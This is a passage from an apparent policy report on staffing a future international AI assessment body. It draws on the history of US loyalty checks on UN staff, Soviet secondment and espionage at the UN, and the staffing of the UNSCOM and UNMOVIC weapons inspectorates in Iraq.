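Supporters of the investigations could point out that the UN had its headquarters in New York and that American soldiers were fighting in Korea under a UN mandate. Acheson did not see how anyone loyal to Moscow could be a devoted employee of an organisation resisting communist forces there. The suspicions had some basis. Time reported that, after the first hearings, nearly everybody would admit that about 50 American communists or suspected communists had moved from government jobs in Washington to the Secretariat. Lie acknowledged that he had worried for years about subversives on his staff.

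Some foreign governments accepted part of this argument. In the General Assembly in April 1953, Liberia's delegate said that no one questioned the United States' right to investigate its own citizens, and that each state must be the judge of its own security. Britain's delegate wanted the Secretary-General to give host countries reasonable assurance about their security while protecting the staff's independence. If an American on Lie's staff was a spy, Lie would probably have to learn it from Washington.

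These arguments justify telling the Secretary-General about evidence of espionage, but not a political test for every American applicant, including those who wanted to work on public health or farming. The Liberian delegate also warned that the Secretary-General could not have a different personnel policy for each nationality. If every member had followed the American example, every employee would have needed to stay in favour with their own government. Diplomats from several countries privately told the Americans that this would make it impossible to maintain an independent staff.

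### The Tribunal and the International Court of Justice

Some of the Americans whom Lie had dismissed took their cases to the UN Administrative Tribunal, which hears disputes between the organisation and its staff. The Tribunal awarded compensation in eleven cases, and the Secretary-General asked the General Assembly for $179,420 to pay it. Members disagreed over whether the Assembly could refuse to provide the money, so it asked the International Court of Justice.

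The International Court of Justice concluded, by nine votes to three, that the General Assembly could not refuse to pay compensation awarded by the United Nations Administrative Tribunal. According to the summary of the court's *Effects of Awards of Compensation Made by the United Nations Administrative Tribunal* (1954), the judges found that the Assembly had created a real court and not an advisory committee, because the Tribunal's statute described its decisions as judgments, made them final and allowed no appeal. The Secretary-General signs employees' contracts on behalf of the United Nations as a whole, so a judgment against him binds the whole organisation, including the Assembly.

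Opponents of payment argued that the UN Charter gives the Assembly control of the budget and does not mention a staff tribunal. The court replied that the power to create one was implied, because the Secretariat could not work efficiently without it. It added that control of the budget did not entitle the Assembly to ignore the organisation's legal obligations. Members who disliked the system could amend the Tribunal's statute to allow review of its judgments.

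The court's opinion meant that the UN would have to pay compensation when the Tribunal found a dismissal wrongful, even if a powerful member state had wanted it. This protected only people with contracts, so it did not cover the rejected applicants. The court did not examine the dismissals, and its opinion did not reinstate anyone.

### Two American courts reject the order

Applicants had more success in American courts, but only after thirty years. David Ozonoff, a doctor and public health expert, underwent a full FBI investigation in 1970 for a six-month WHO appointment. The government cleared him after several months, and he wrote a monograph for the WHO. When he wanted to work there again, it required a new loyalty check. Ozonoff sued, arguing that the programme discouraged him from expressing opinions and joining organisations.

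In *Ozonoff v. Berzak*, Breyer (1984) wrote the appeal court's judgment in Ozonoff's favour. The Supreme Court had held that the government may punish advocacy of violence only if it is meant to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. The order's references to "revolution" and "sedition" went much further, and could cover a person who merely argued for radical change. The government could not avoid the problem by denying people a job instead of imprisoning them, because people who wanted the job would still watch what they said.

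The government replied that its opinions were only advisory and that the president has wide powers over foreign affairs. Breyer answered that an unfavourable opinion would very probably keep an applicant from getting the job, since nothing suggested that international organisations routinely ignored such opinions. On foreign affairs, he said that Ozonoff was a doctor who wanted to fight disease and would not represent the United States, so the government had less reason to check his loyalty than that of a worker in a defence plant. The court limited its ruling to applicants to the WHO.

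William Hinton, a Pennsylvania farmer who had written several books about China, had worked for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) on a grassland project in Inner Mongolia. The US government cleared him under its loyalty programme in 1980, 1981 and 1982. In 1983 no clearance came, and the FAO told him that it could not complete his appointment without the government's report. Hinton returned to the same project as an employee of the Chinese government. His clearance arrived in April 1984, eight days after the two sides in his lawsuit met before the judge.

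Troutman found that the government could not lawfully enforce any part of the order. The order never defined "derogatory information" or "loyalty", so applicants could not know what might count against them. It also let the government send allegations to an employer before the person had a hearing, which could make the hearing pointless. And it covered every post, including those that involved nothing sensitive. An investigation limited to people who would read hazardous AI evidence would avoid that last objection, but would still need clear criteria.

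The government's argument in the case shows how easily a security check can become a political one. Its lawyers suggested that an international organisation might put someone like Hinton on a team "balanced" to reflect its members' conflicting interests, and wrongly assume that American interests were fairly represented. But under Article 100 of the UN Charter, UN staff are not supposed to represent their governments. If Washington applied the same reasoning to an AI body, it could reject an American scientist for doubting that Chinese models were as dangerous as the US government claimed. It might then never need to instruct the remaining Americans, because it would have chosen people who already agreed with it.

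### Whether the order still applies

The Office of the Federal Register lists four amendments to the order, the last from 1978, and no revocation. The loyalty board's rules were still in the 2012 Code of Federal Regulations, 26 years after Troutman's judgment.

The US loyalty program for UN staff appears to have no force in practice. *U.S. Loyalty Program for Certain UN Employees Declared Unconstitutional* (Roy, 1986) quotes an injunction that bars the government from advising any international organisation on the loyalty of Hinton "or any other United States citizen". The government appealed, then asked the court to dismiss the appeal. The National Archives still describes the checks in the present tense, but its guide is undated and does not mention the injunction.

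Troutman did not rule out a narrower programme. He declined to decide whether the president has any power over Americans' employment at international organisations, and told the government to define its interest more precisely if it wanted to try again. Its interest in an AI body could be more precise than its interest in the UN was, because some of the body's staff would read American secrets. Washington could then decide whether to clear an American to read them, as it does for NATO posts, without giving the body an opinion on the person's politics.

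## Soviet officials lent to the United Nations

The Soviet Union controlled its nationals at the UN far more closely than the United States did, because they remained Soviet employees. Moscow chose every Soviet citizen who joined the Secretariat, lent them to the UN for about five years and then called them home. None of the roughly 200 Soviet professionals there had a permanent contract, according to Geran's *The Many Ways the U.N. Serves the USSR* (1984), a report for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American research institute.

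Governments could lawfully lend staff to the UN, a practice called secondment. The General Assembly had allowed fixed-term appointments since 1946 and later encouraged them as a way to bring in more people from new member states. But a government that gave instructions to the staff it had lent violated Article 100 of the UN Charter.

Moscow had sent few people to the UN before 1954. It regarded the organisation as pro-American and feared that Soviet citizens would defect if they became international civil servants. It took more interest once Nikita Khrushchev saw that newly independent states would change the UN's character, but it still rejected the idea of staff without national loyalties. In 1975 a Soviet delegate told a General Assembly committee that the UN's staff belonged to their own countries and were not "citizens of the world". This argument served Moscow's interests but had some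 basis. Americans and western Europeans had held more than their share of posts from the beginning, so Soviet officials could see the Secretariat as Western even if officials in Washington thought it neutral.

### Chosen in Moscow and managed from the mission

The most detailed description of the system is the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Soviet Presence in the U.N. Secretariat* (1985). US intelligence agencies wrote it for the committee, so it is an adversary's account, and it identifies few of its sources. The agencies counted 773 Soviet nationals in the UN system in 1984, including 469 at the UN itself, 69 at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), 59 at UNESCO and 51 at the World Health Organization.

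A Soviet scientist needed a ministry's nomination to get one of these jobs. The Foreign Ministry told other ministries about expected vacancies and collected their nominations. The KGB investigated each candidate's background, and a department of the Communist Party's Central Committee then screened the candidate again. Nominations for the highest Soviet post in the Secretariat went to the Politburo, the country's ruling body. The UN's information office in Moscow prepared the application papers, but the KGB staffed and controlled that office.

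While abroad, the scientist reported to the Soviet mission, the country's diplomatic office at the UN, before reporting to the UN. The mission gave the scientist instructions, reviewed their UN work and assessed their performance. A KGB security officer watched for signs of disloyalty. Soviet staff had to report every contact with a foreigner, so they avoided meeting Western friends in the UN's restaurants. They also reported each year on how useful their post was to the Soviet Union, which helped the Foreign Ministry decide where to place people.

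Each employee also had to hand their entire UN salary to a finance clerk at the mission, who gave back what a mission employee of the same rank earned, plus 10 percent. The agencies estimated that the Soviet government made about $20 million a year from this across the UN system. According to Geran, Soviet staff at the Secretariat alone earned $22.7 million a year, of which about $15.2 million ended up in Moscow. The agencies traced the practice to the early 1960s, when the Soviet ambassador in Vienna complained that recent graduates at international organisations earned three times his salary and were buying Western cars.

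Soviet officials at the United Nations had UN contracts and had sworn to take no instructions from any government, but in practice the Soviet state was still their employer. An international salary is supposed to make staff less dependent on their governments, but the Soviet mission decided how much of it these officials could keep and whether they had a career afterwards.

This control allowed Moscow to direct its staff at the UN. Soviet officials passed information to their mission, which learned of UN proposals early enough to influence them. They also shaped what the UN published. The agencies wrote that a document for a 1983 UN trade conference in Belgrade compared Soviet and Western aid so misleadingly that the United States protested. Both practices would worry an AI body, where a mission that saw an early draft could press for a milder finding before rival governments knew the draft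 existed.

### What the KGB's vetting was for

The Soviet government vetted the staff it lent to the UN very well by the ordinary standards of a security clearance. But it was checking whether candidates would follow its instructions, and UN staff swear an oath not to take instructions from any government. The UN therefore had less reason to rely on a candidate's oath the better the candidate did in the Soviet vetting.

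The agencies estimated that about a quarter of the Soviets in the Secretariat were intelligence officers. The others had to help the KGB when it asked. The KGB invented life stories for its officers, and the Foreign Ministry entered them on the application forms. If the UN had asked Moscow to confirm one of these stories, it would have been asking the government that had invented it.

The Soviet system could place loyal people throughout the UN Secretariat, but its screening did not stop one of its most trusted officials from passing secrets to its main rival. Arkady Shevchenko, a former adviser to the Soviet foreign minister, became an under-secretary-general in 1973, the highest-ranking Soviet official at the UN. He defected in April 1978. According to Time's *Breaking with Moscow*, his memoir revealed that he had already been working for the CIA for two and a half years.

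The KGB was also interested in the UN's personnel files, which could reveal employees' money problems, grievances or other weaknesses. Soviet staff in the personnel offices could read these files, and a Soviet official was head of personnel in Geneva from 1978 to 1983. An AI body that vetted its own staff would hold much more sensitive files, covering the finances and relatives of everyone who read hazardous AI evidence. It would have to keep those files away from staff whose governments might use them to recruit spies.

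### How much other evidence supports the American account

Shevchenko described the same system from the inside. He said he often attended morning briefings at the Soviet mission and received explicit instructions on how to do his UN job, according to *Spying at the U.N*, a New York Times article (Sciolino, 1985). "Every Soviet national who takes the organization's oath must commit perjury," he wrote. His duties included finding UN jobs for intelligence agents, and he said 13 of the 20 diplomats assigned to him at the mission were spies, according to U.S. News & World Report's *At United Nations, a Haven of Soviet Spies* (1985).

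His testimony is not fully independent of the Senate report. The CIA had questioned him at length years earlier, so the agencies may have been partly repeating what he had told them. He also had a book to sell and charged $6,000 to $12,000 per lecture.

Estimates of the number of spies vary, partly because they cover different groups. The FBI told Geran that about a third of the Soviet professionals in the Secretariat worked for intelligence services. The Los Angeles Times' *Order for Soviet U.N. Staff Cut Long Planned, U.S. Says* reports that American officials cited Shevchenko's higher estimate of 40 to 60 percent of Soviet personnel at the UN. The government of neutral Switzerland estimated in 1980 that at least 200 of the roughly 650 Soviet officials in the country were spying, although not all of them worked for the UN. The Cipher Brief, an American security publication, reports the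 Swiss figure in an article about a British Foreign Office file declassified in 2021.

According to the same article, the FBI arrested two Soviet employees of the Secretariat at a New Jersey shopping mall in May 1978. They had come to collect an orange juice carton containing microfilm of American anti-submarine secrets, left for them by a supposed informant in the US Navy who was working for the FBI. The two men had no diplomatic immunity and were convicted.

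A prosecution can expose spies, but it provides little evidence about the much larger number of people who simply did their UN work as the mission wished. The best evidence about them comes from UN officials who had worked with Shevchenko. Some told Sciolino that Shevchenko's book held few surprises, because it had long been an open secret that staff from the Soviet bloc owed their first allegiance to their governments.

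A diplomat at the Soviet mission told Sciolino that nobody there would comment on the book. In March 1986, after Washington ordered the Soviet Union to reduce the mission's staff, the Soviet news agency Tass accused the United States of using the UN's location in New York for espionage. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets, Irate Over U.N. Staff Cuts, Charge U.S. With Own Spy Motive*, Tass also alleged that the National Security Agency had an unwritten agreement with cable companies to intercept messages to UN missions. The Cipher Brief writer thought that Western governments had surely used the UN as cover for spies too, though documentary evidence is scarce. Even if they had, there is no sign that they managed all their nationals in the Secretariat as the Soviet Union did.

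### What the United States could do about it

The Secretary-General was in a weak position to stop the practice. The agencies noted that Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, who held the post from 1982, had blocked some Soviet personnel moves but needed Soviet support for his diplomacy. They found that the UN had made no comprehensive effort to enforce its rules against officials acting for a government. The head of an AI body would face the same difficulty with the United States or China, because the body could not do its work without them.

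The United States therefore used its powers as the host country. It already restricted Soviet diplomats' travel, but Soviet employees of the Secretariat could go anywhere in the country, and their UN identification did not show their nationality. One of them, a military intelligence officer, had toured research institutes posing as a German who worked on the law of the sea. In 1985 Congress extended the limits on diplomats to Secretariat staff from the Soviet Union and certain other countries, as the Heritage Foundation's *Soviet Espionage at the United Nations* explains. The law remains in force, and the text in Counsel Stack's *Application of travel restrictions to personnel of certain countries and organizations* still refers to the missions of the Soviet Union.

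In March 1986 the Reagan administration ordered the Soviet mission to cut its staff from 275 to 170 in four stages by 1988. It limited the missions of Ukraine and Byelorussia, Soviet republics with their own UN seats, to ten diplomats each. American officials said the order was a response to years of spying, not to a particular incident. They expected Moscow to look for replacements. In a cable that month, the State Department (1986) planned to warn four of Moscow's eastern European allies that it would limit their missions too if they took over the work.

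These measures made it harder to meet an informant in another city and left fewer people to manage the Secretariat staff. But a Soviet employee of the UN could still read a draft at work and describe it at the mission that evening. The mission order did not remove Soviets on the UN payroll, because the United States had no authority over whom the Secretary-General employed.

### Vladimir Yakimetz

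The Soviet system depended on lent officials having no alternative to Soviet service. Shevchenko tried to keep his UN post after breaking with Moscow in 1978. Five years later, Vladimir Yakimetz, a more junior official, went to court over whether an official who had broken with his government could stay at the UN.

Yakimetz joined the UN in 1977 as a reviser of Russian translations and later moved to its planning office. On 8 February 1983 his superior told him he intended to ask for an extension of Yakimetz's contract, which would expire that December. Yakimetz applied for asylum in the United States the next day and resigned from the Soviet government's service the day after.

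The UN did not renew Yakimetz's contract. The UN's official summary of the case (United Nations, 1987) quotes a newspaper interview in which the Secretary-General's executive assistant said that "Soviet consent was essential" and that the Soviets had refused. Yakimetz argued that the UN had not properly considered him for a career post. The General Assembly had said that staff with five years of good service on fixed-term contracts should receive "every reasonable consideration" for such a post.

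In June 1984 the UN Administrative Tribunal rejected Yakimetz's claim. It held that he had no right to expect a renewal, because a loan could not be extended without the lending government's consent. The Secretary-General could have given him a career appointment without Soviet consent but did not have to. The Tribunal accepted the Secretary-General's statement that he had considered Yakimetz fairly, and did not ask when or how he had done so.

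A review committee then asked the International Court of Justice whether the Tribunal had made a legal error. The court, which could not retry the case, found unanimously in May 1987 that the Tribunal had not failed to exercise its jurisdiction, and by 11 votes to three that it had not misapplied the Charter. The judges observed that the Tribunal might have concluded from the officials' remarks that Soviet consent had mattered more than the Secretary-General admitted, but misjudging the evidence would not have been an error of Charter law.

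The Tribunal had also referred to a "widely held belief" that staff who break with their home countries no longer meet the conditions for working at the UN. The court traced this belief to comments by some delegates in 1953, which the General Assembly had never adopted as a resolution, but it let the judgment stand. Yakimetz lost his job after leaving his government's service, even though his superiors had wanted to keep him. Other lent officials could conclude that they too might lose their UN jobs if they refused an instruction from their governments.

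### Three Chinese employees challenge their recall

Three years later, the UN Administrative Tribunal reached a different result in a case about China, *Judgement No. 482* of May 1990. The case concerned Rong Qiu, Kefu Zhou and Jiping Yao, who made written records of speeches in Chinese. They had trained on a UN course in Beijing, passed the UN's examination and joined in 1984 on five-year contracts that described them as "on secondment from the Government of China".

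In 1989 their department recommended all three for appointments that could lead to a permanent career. The UN's personnel office instead asked China to extend their loans by two years. China agreed to extend them only until the end of December and said it would recommend successors. By then the three had objected to the Chinese government's treatment of that year's student demonstrations in Beijing, and they told the UN they were afraid to go home. They also said that China had repeatedly demanded their salaries, and that of the six people who had joined their unit together, China wanted to remove only those who had refused to pay.

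The Secretary-General refused them career posts. His office argued that Chinese diplomats had to be confident that the UN would record their words fairly, and that political hostility among colleagues would disrupt the work. It also wanted Chinese language staff to keep rotating home, because the rotation supported the training course in Beijing.

The Tribunal found that the three had never been genuinely seconded. A genuine secondment requires a job to return to and written terms agreed by the government, the UN and the employee. The UN could produce no such agreement, and Zhou had never had a job before his training. The Secretary-General was therefore wrong to rely on China's decision about their contracts. He also violated Articles 100 and 101 of the Charter by withholding career posts because the Chinese mission objected.

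The judges were equally critical of the prediction that the three would cause trouble. Nobody had complained about their work or their conduct towards colleagues, so the UN was punishing them for things they had not done. An AI body would need to be careful about refusing a Chinese assessor access because of what their government might tell them to do. It could instead limit what any single assessor sees, whatever their nationality, without accusing anyone of disloyalty.

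The Tribunal ordered career appointments for all three, or three years' pay each if the Secretary-General decided to compensate them instead. For procedural reasons, it did not rule on their request to be repaid the money they had handed to the Chinese mission. The allegation that China penalised those who refused to pay therefore rests on the employees' own account. The case is also evidence only of how China treated some of its UN staff in the 1980s, not of what it does today.

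The judgment gave lent staff limited protection, because a government could avoid the same result by giving its candidates real jobs and signing proper agreements before it sent them to the UN. If the Chinese cryptographer were a professor on written leave from a state university, for example, Beijing's refusal to extend the loan would carry legal weight. But the Tribunal also held that a rotation system must allow career appointments. An AI body could write its staff rules from the start to let lent experts apply for permanent posts without their government's permission.

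### The case for borrowing experts

The Tribunal did not want to abolish rotation. It thought the system supplied the UN with trained Chinese linguists and returned them to China with better foreign language skills. An AI body would have a similar reason to borrow people. Few specialists can judge what an advanced model can do, and many would not give up a research career for a permanent post. Their knowledge would also go out of date if they stayed away from research for long.

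Lending staff was also common outside the Soviet bloc. Sciolino cited a 1984 UN document showing that more than 70 countries had civil servants on loan to the organisation. West Germany and Japan topped up their employees' UN salaries, although UN rules prohibited outside pay. The United States compensated its officials for any financial loss when they returned to government. Jeane Kirkpatrick, the departing American ambassador to the UN, thought the UN should never have accepted officials on loan. But she and other critics objected most strongly to the Soviet practice of filling posts only with government employees.

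Governments could also gain influence without formally lending officials. *"Exclusive Preserves" and the New Soviet Policy Toward the UN Secretariat*, an academic article, describes how several influential states, including the United States, reserved particular senior posts for their own nationals from soon after the UN was founded. The Soviet Union was the most persistent and claimed the widest range of posts. A Western ambassador told Sciolino that it was natural for a country's nationals to tell their ambassador what was happening at the UN.

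Permanent staff could also work for a government other than their own. According to the Senate committee's report, the KGB recruited UN employees from other countries, and Soviet staff in the personnel offices could help these recruits get jobs or obstruct the promotion of people who refused to cooperate. A career contract would not have stopped a recruited employee from copying a document.

Brian Urquhart, a Briton who had worked for the UN for 39 years, nevertheless thought that the idea of an independent staff worked "to a surprisingly large extent". The two court cases suggest one reason to keep it. Yakimetz and the three Chinese employees had all broken with their governments, and all four lost their jobs when their fixed-term contracts ended. Permanent contracts cannot protect relatives or stop willing informants, but they let staff who want to be independent refuse instructions from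 home and still have a salary and, in most circumstances, a job.

The Soviet Union eventually loosened its system of lending officials. By the end of 1990, nine of the 194 Soviet nationals in the posts that the UN distributes among countries had career appointments.

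## Weapons inspectors in Iraq: from lent experts to United Nations employees

In 1991, as the Soviet Union was loosening its control over its UN staff, the Security Council created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles after the Gulf War. UNSCOM relied almost entirely on experts lent by governments, many of them Western. At the end of 1999 the Council replaced it with the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), which hired its own staff. The two bodies inspected the same country with much the same powers, so they allow an unusually close comparison of lent experts and international staff.

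The IAEA ran the nuclear inspections throughout with a special unit called the Action Team, which kept using lent experts after UNMOVIC had largely stopped. The Action Team's record therefore helps separate the effects of UNMOVIC's staffing rules from those of other changes.

### Why UNSCOM borrowed its experts

Governments lent and paid almost all of UNSCOM's headquarters staff and inspectors, according to the *Compendium*, a history of both UNSCOM and its successor, UNMOVIC, published by UNMOVIC. Ewen Buchanan, a spokesman for UNSCOM and then UNMOVIC, described his recruitment in an interview with Krasno (2001), *Yale-UN Oral History Interview*. UNSCOM had asked the British Foreign Office to find somebody, and a former colleague there offered Buchanan the job. The Foreign Office paid his salary, although he had already left the diplomatic service. The UN paid salaries only to support staff,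 such as secretaries and travel clerks, and gave inspectors about $100 a day for hotels and other costs in Iraq.

UNSCOM relied on experts lent by governments partly because it was short of money. The Security Council expected the work to take a year at most and gave UNSCOM no regular budget. Rolf Ekéus, its first chairman, spent much of his time asking governments for funds. France gave protective suits, Britain gave computers and Germany gave helicopters. From 1996 UNSCOM received 0.8 percent of the proceeds of Iraq's permitted oil sales, which made it less dependent on donors. Governments still lent it staff.

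UNSCOM also needed skills that the UN did not have. Few people had ever produced chemical or biological weapons in bulk, and they came from a handful of states. Borrowing from governments was also fast. Buchanan said the UN's purchasing system took six months to supply a photocopier, whereas a government could deliver computers the next day. UNSCOM had its first team in Iraq within two months of its creation.

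But UNSCOM could only borrow experts from governments willing to lend them. Buchanan admitted that the teams had a "western Anglo-Saxon" bias and said many other governments had declined to send people. China offered no experts until after Richard Butler succeeded Ekéus in 1997.

American influence was even stronger in the nuclear inspections. Kelley (2023), an American nuclear weapons engineer whom the US Department of Energy had lent to the IAEA, describes them in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*. Almost all the American inspectors came from the department's intelligence offices. One of the Action Team's two deputy leaders was always American, and from 1992 to 2004 that deputy was always on loan from a US national laboratory and the intelligence community. The United States had first offered to send its whole nuclear emergency team, with several hundred people on call and its own aircraft.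 Kelley thinks this would have overwhelmed the mission, and that a purely American team would have lacked credibility because the United States had just led the war.

### What the lent experts found

In September 1991 the Action Team raided two office buildings it had learned of from American intelligence. About 90 percent of the inspectors were Americans, and many of the team could read Arabic, so they could quickly pick out the important papers. Iraqi officials took back what the team had seized at the first building. At the second, the inspectors refused to hand anything over, and the Iraqis kept them in the car park for several days. The team got two progress reports on the nuclear weapons programme out of the country, which guided its work for years.

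Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States also sent specialists who had followed Iraq's purchases of uranium enrichment equipment for years and who searched for machines by serial number. The IAEA's own inspectors were trained to audit nuclear material, not to recognise a weapons factory. Kelley thinks that without foreign experts and satellite pictures, the Action Team would almost certainly have missed the enrichment plants.

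UNSCOM supervised the destruction of many chemical weapons and uncovered programmes that Iraq had denied. In 1996 a team under the Dutch inspector Cees Wolterbeek entered a partly bombed bunker at Iraq's main chemical weapons site and recovered a safe. According to Krasno, it held documents on 3.9 tons of VX, a nerve agent that Iraq had at first denied producing. Iraq had also denied having biological weapons, but in late 1995 it admitted filling 157 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. Inspectors later found traces of such agents on more warheads than Iraq had declared.

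Lent experts were only partly responsible for uncovering Iraq's biological weapons. Iraq admitted making them after Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of much of the weapons work, defected to Jordan. The Iraqi government then blamed Kamel for hiding the weapons programmes and handed over about 155 boxes of documents.

### How American and British intelligence used the teams

Participants acknowledge that UNSCOM and the Action Team exchanged information with intelligence services. The United States set up an office in Bahrain called the Gateway, where Western intelligence officers briefed inspectors on their way into Iraq and questioned them on their way out. Some American and British inspectors received more detailed briefings than their colleagues. The Action Team's daily reports and photographs routinely went to the five permanent members of the Security Council. In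 an October 1991 headline cited by Kelley, the Los Angeles Times reported that the UN had conceded that inspectors passed Iraqi nuclear data to Washington. Ekéus accepted that inspectors might take some information home, and Buchanan called this "impossible to police".

This exchange could still serve the UN's purposes, because governments were more likely to provide good leads if they learned whether their earlier ones had been right. The more serious allegation was that governments used the inspections for ends unrelated to disarmament.

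Newspapers made that allegation in January 1999, mostly on the word of unnamed sources. Lashmar and Usborne (1999), in *MI6 officers worked in Iraq as UN inspectors*, reported that Britain's foreign intelligence service had placed officers in the teams from soon after 1991. The Foreign Office would not comment. They also summarised American press reports that information from the inspections had helped choose targets for the American and British air strikes of December 1998. According to these reports, the United States had supplied UNSCOM with a device to listen to Iraqi officers and kept control of it. Only Americans, Britons, Australians and New Zealanders could see everything it picked up, while Israel, France and Russia were excluded. Buchanan noted that the American government had not denied the stories, though it often refuses to discuss such matters.

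The people involved still disagreed about whether UNSCOM's leaders had known. Buchanan distinguished between UNSCOM willingly collecting information for Washington and Washington secretly exploiting its operations. Butler said publicly that he had not authorised anyone to use the inspections as cover. Krasno, who co-wrote a history of the inspections, said that Butler's memoir acknowledges the listening devices but denies that they were for American use, and that he withdrew them because they were not very useful. Kelley is much more critical, writing that UNSCOM's New York office let some missile inspectors plant sensors unrelated to their mandate, which ruined its reputation. But Kelley worked on the nuclear side and had returned to an American laboratory by 1995, so this is not a first-hand account. Krasno and her co-author found no evidence of spying, though Buchanan replied that this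 depended on the definition of spying.

The definition was difficult because the same information could serve both purposes. By 1996 UNSCOM believed that Iraq's security services and the Special Republican Guard were hiding weapons documents. These organisations also protected Saddam Hussein. A recording of their officers could help inspectors find a hidden archive or help an air force find the president's guards. Transcripts of an AI model breaking a cipher could also serve both purposes.

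A stricter background investigation would not have prevented any of this. If the newspaper reports were right, the governments concerned had chosen the inspectors because they were trusted intelligence officers. Iraq objected to those inspectors for much the same reason that the United States could object to a Chinese assessor. But Iraq had lost a war, and the Security Council gave it no say over inspectors' nationalities, though Iraq still barred Americans for a time. The United States, by contrast, could refuse Chinese assessors from the outset.

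### Leaks to Iraq

Some information also leaked from the inspectors to the Iraqis. When UNSCOM and the Action Team interviewed Kamel in Jordan in 1995, UNSCOM brought an interpreter it had hired on contract. As soon as Kamel saw the man, he told the inspectors to get him out of the room, saying, "He works for me!" Kelley takes this to mean that the interpreter may have been working for both sides, and blames the UN's lack of means to vet new staff.

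A background investigation might have helped here, but the interpreter's home state was not necessarily the best choice to conduct it. Many of the interpreters came from Middle Eastern countries other than Iraq, and police files in those countries might not have shown a connection to Baghdad. A foreign intelligence service that was watching Iraqi agents would have been more likely to know of one. To use that knowledge, UNSCOM would have had to tell the service whom it planned to hire and trust the answer.

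Other leaks came from inspectors who wanted to save time. The United States drew maps of Iraqi sites from secret satellite photographs and forbade inspectors to show them to Iraqi officials. Inspectors broke the rule almost at once, and some UNSCOM inspectors showed the Iraqis secret aerial photographs to "move things along more quickly". The Iraqis adopted the building numbers on the American maps. Inspectors later obtained documents that used Iraq's own numbers, but Iraq refused to explain how the two systems matched, and the teams often could not work it out. These inspectors seem to have been impatient rather than disloyal, so checks of their finances and foreign contacts would probably have missed the problem. Training and stricter control of the documents would have addressed it more directly.

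The United States, which had a full clearance system, also released sensitive material from the inspections. The Action Team had shared some parts of Iraq's nuclear declaration only with the Council's permanent members, because those parts could help someone build a bomb. After the 2003 invasion, a US Army office that was publishing captured Iraqi documents put parts of a draft of that declaration online, including information on bomb design. The IAEA's Iraq office noticed, and the United States was asked to take the material down. Kelley says it is unclear how many people had already seen or copied it.

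UNSCOM encrypted its communications with help from a member state. The encryption was secure enough against Iraq, but according to UNMOVIC's own history, some countries could probably have broken it at considerable cost. The inspectors accepted this because they mainly needed to hide their plans from Iraq. An AI body could not make the same choice, because the United States and China would own its most sensitive evidence and also be the states best able to intercept it.

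### The Amorim panel and resolution 1284

UNSCOM's inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, shortly before the air strikes. Iraq then said it would not let them return, according to IPS's *Disarmament Report Gives Push to Monitoring Work* (1999). In January the Security Council asked three panels, all led by Celso Amorim, the Brazilian ambassador to the UN, to review its policy on Iraq. The Arms Control Association, an American research group, says Iraq at first refused to cooperate with the disarmament panel, then sent it reports disputing the inspectors' claims.

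Fourteen of the panel's 20 members came from UNSCOM and the IAEA, and the panel recommended monitoring that would be "if anything, more intrusive", as Springer reported in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. Amorim (1999) sent the panel's report to the Council in his *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the panels*.

Accounts differ on whether the panel wanted to abolish UNSCOM. UNMOVIC's history says the panel recommended a new and fully independent organisation. But Disarmament Diplomacy's *UN Disarmament Panel Makes Recommendations on Iraq*, written at the time, says the panel left open whether UNSCOM, a new body or a thoroughly reformed one should do the work. The panel wanted the inspectorate to have "a clear United Nations identity", a phrase UNMOVIC's founders later used to justify their staffing rules.

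The Council created UNMOVIC in resolution 1284 on 17 December 1999. Eleven members voted for it, none voted against, and China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstained, according to the United Nations (1999). The resolution offered to suspend sanctions for renewable periods of 120 days once Iraq had cooperated with the inspectors for 120 days. The Washington Institute says the United States had softened the text to meet French and Russian concerns, but both countries still abstained.

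The sixth paragraph of the resolution, reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *UN Resolution 1284*, made the staff international civil servants, bound by Article 100 of the UN Charter, who were to come from "the broadest possible geographical base".

### UNMOVIC's staffing rules

UNMOVIC's executive chairman, Hans Blix, had 45 days from his appointment to turn this paragraph into an organisational plan, which the United Nations (2000) published in April. Under the plan, the UN would employ and pay most of the staff. Unpaid experts from governments could join only in special circumstances and with the chairman's express approval. About two thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had already left. Those who remained on government contracts could apply for the new jobs but had to compete with everyone else.

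UNMOVIC could also call on a roster of outside specialists for inspections. They had to complete UNMOVIC's training before joining, and received a short UN contract whenever they served. The training covered weapons technology, civilian industry, safety, national sensitivities and how to handle confrontations. It lasted several weeks, whereas UNSCOM had given its chief inspectors three days and let everyone else learn on the job.

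The plan also changed how UNMOVIC received intelligence. Governments could give it only to the chairman or to a single office, whose head would assess it and share sensitive material only with people the chairman named. Information was to flow only from governments to UNMOVIC. Staff could ask a government to clarify a report or tell it what subjects would be useful, but could not offer inspection results in exchange for intelligence.

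The plan relies on recruitment, confidentiality rules, training and a database that staff could consult only on a need-to-know basis. It does not provide for background investigations, so UNMOVIC took over the hiring without replacing whatever checks governments had made on the people they lent.

UNMOVIC could hire people without telling their governments. In October 2002, Mike O'Brien, a Foreign Office minister, told the British Parliament that seven Britons were working full-time for UNMOVIC "as far as we are aware" (Hansard, 2002). UNMOVIC had no obligation to tell the British government that it intended to employ a Briton, or what qualifications the person had. Britain therefore had no formal opportunity to block a candidate, as Hungary could at the European Commission, or to warn UNMOVIC about one.

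The new rules left some ties between inspectors and their governments. UNMOVIC gave its headquarters staff fixed-term contracts, and the roster specialists served only for short periods. A chemist from a state laboratory might still need the laboratory's goodwill after the UN work ended, and a short UN contract offered less protection than a permanent post.

### Speed and expertise

UNMOVIC took much longer to start work than UNSCOM. Its inspectors entered Iraq in November 2002, almost three years after the resolution. Iraq's refusal to admit them explains most of the delay, and UNMOVIC used the time to recruit and train people and write procedures. Between 27 November and 18 March it carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, 88 of which no UN team had inspected before. A new AI body that hired and trained its own assessors would also need time before its first assessment, and might not have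 that time if a company were about to release a dangerous model.

UNMOVIC acknowledged that its staffing policy had drawbacks. In UNSCOM's early years, many countries had sent their best experts for free. UNMOVIC kept perhaps a third of UNSCOM's experienced staff. Once inspections began, it had too few veterans to both lead teams in the field and write the chairman's reports in New York, so its two main divisions competed for them. Its plan to rotate people between the divisions did not work.

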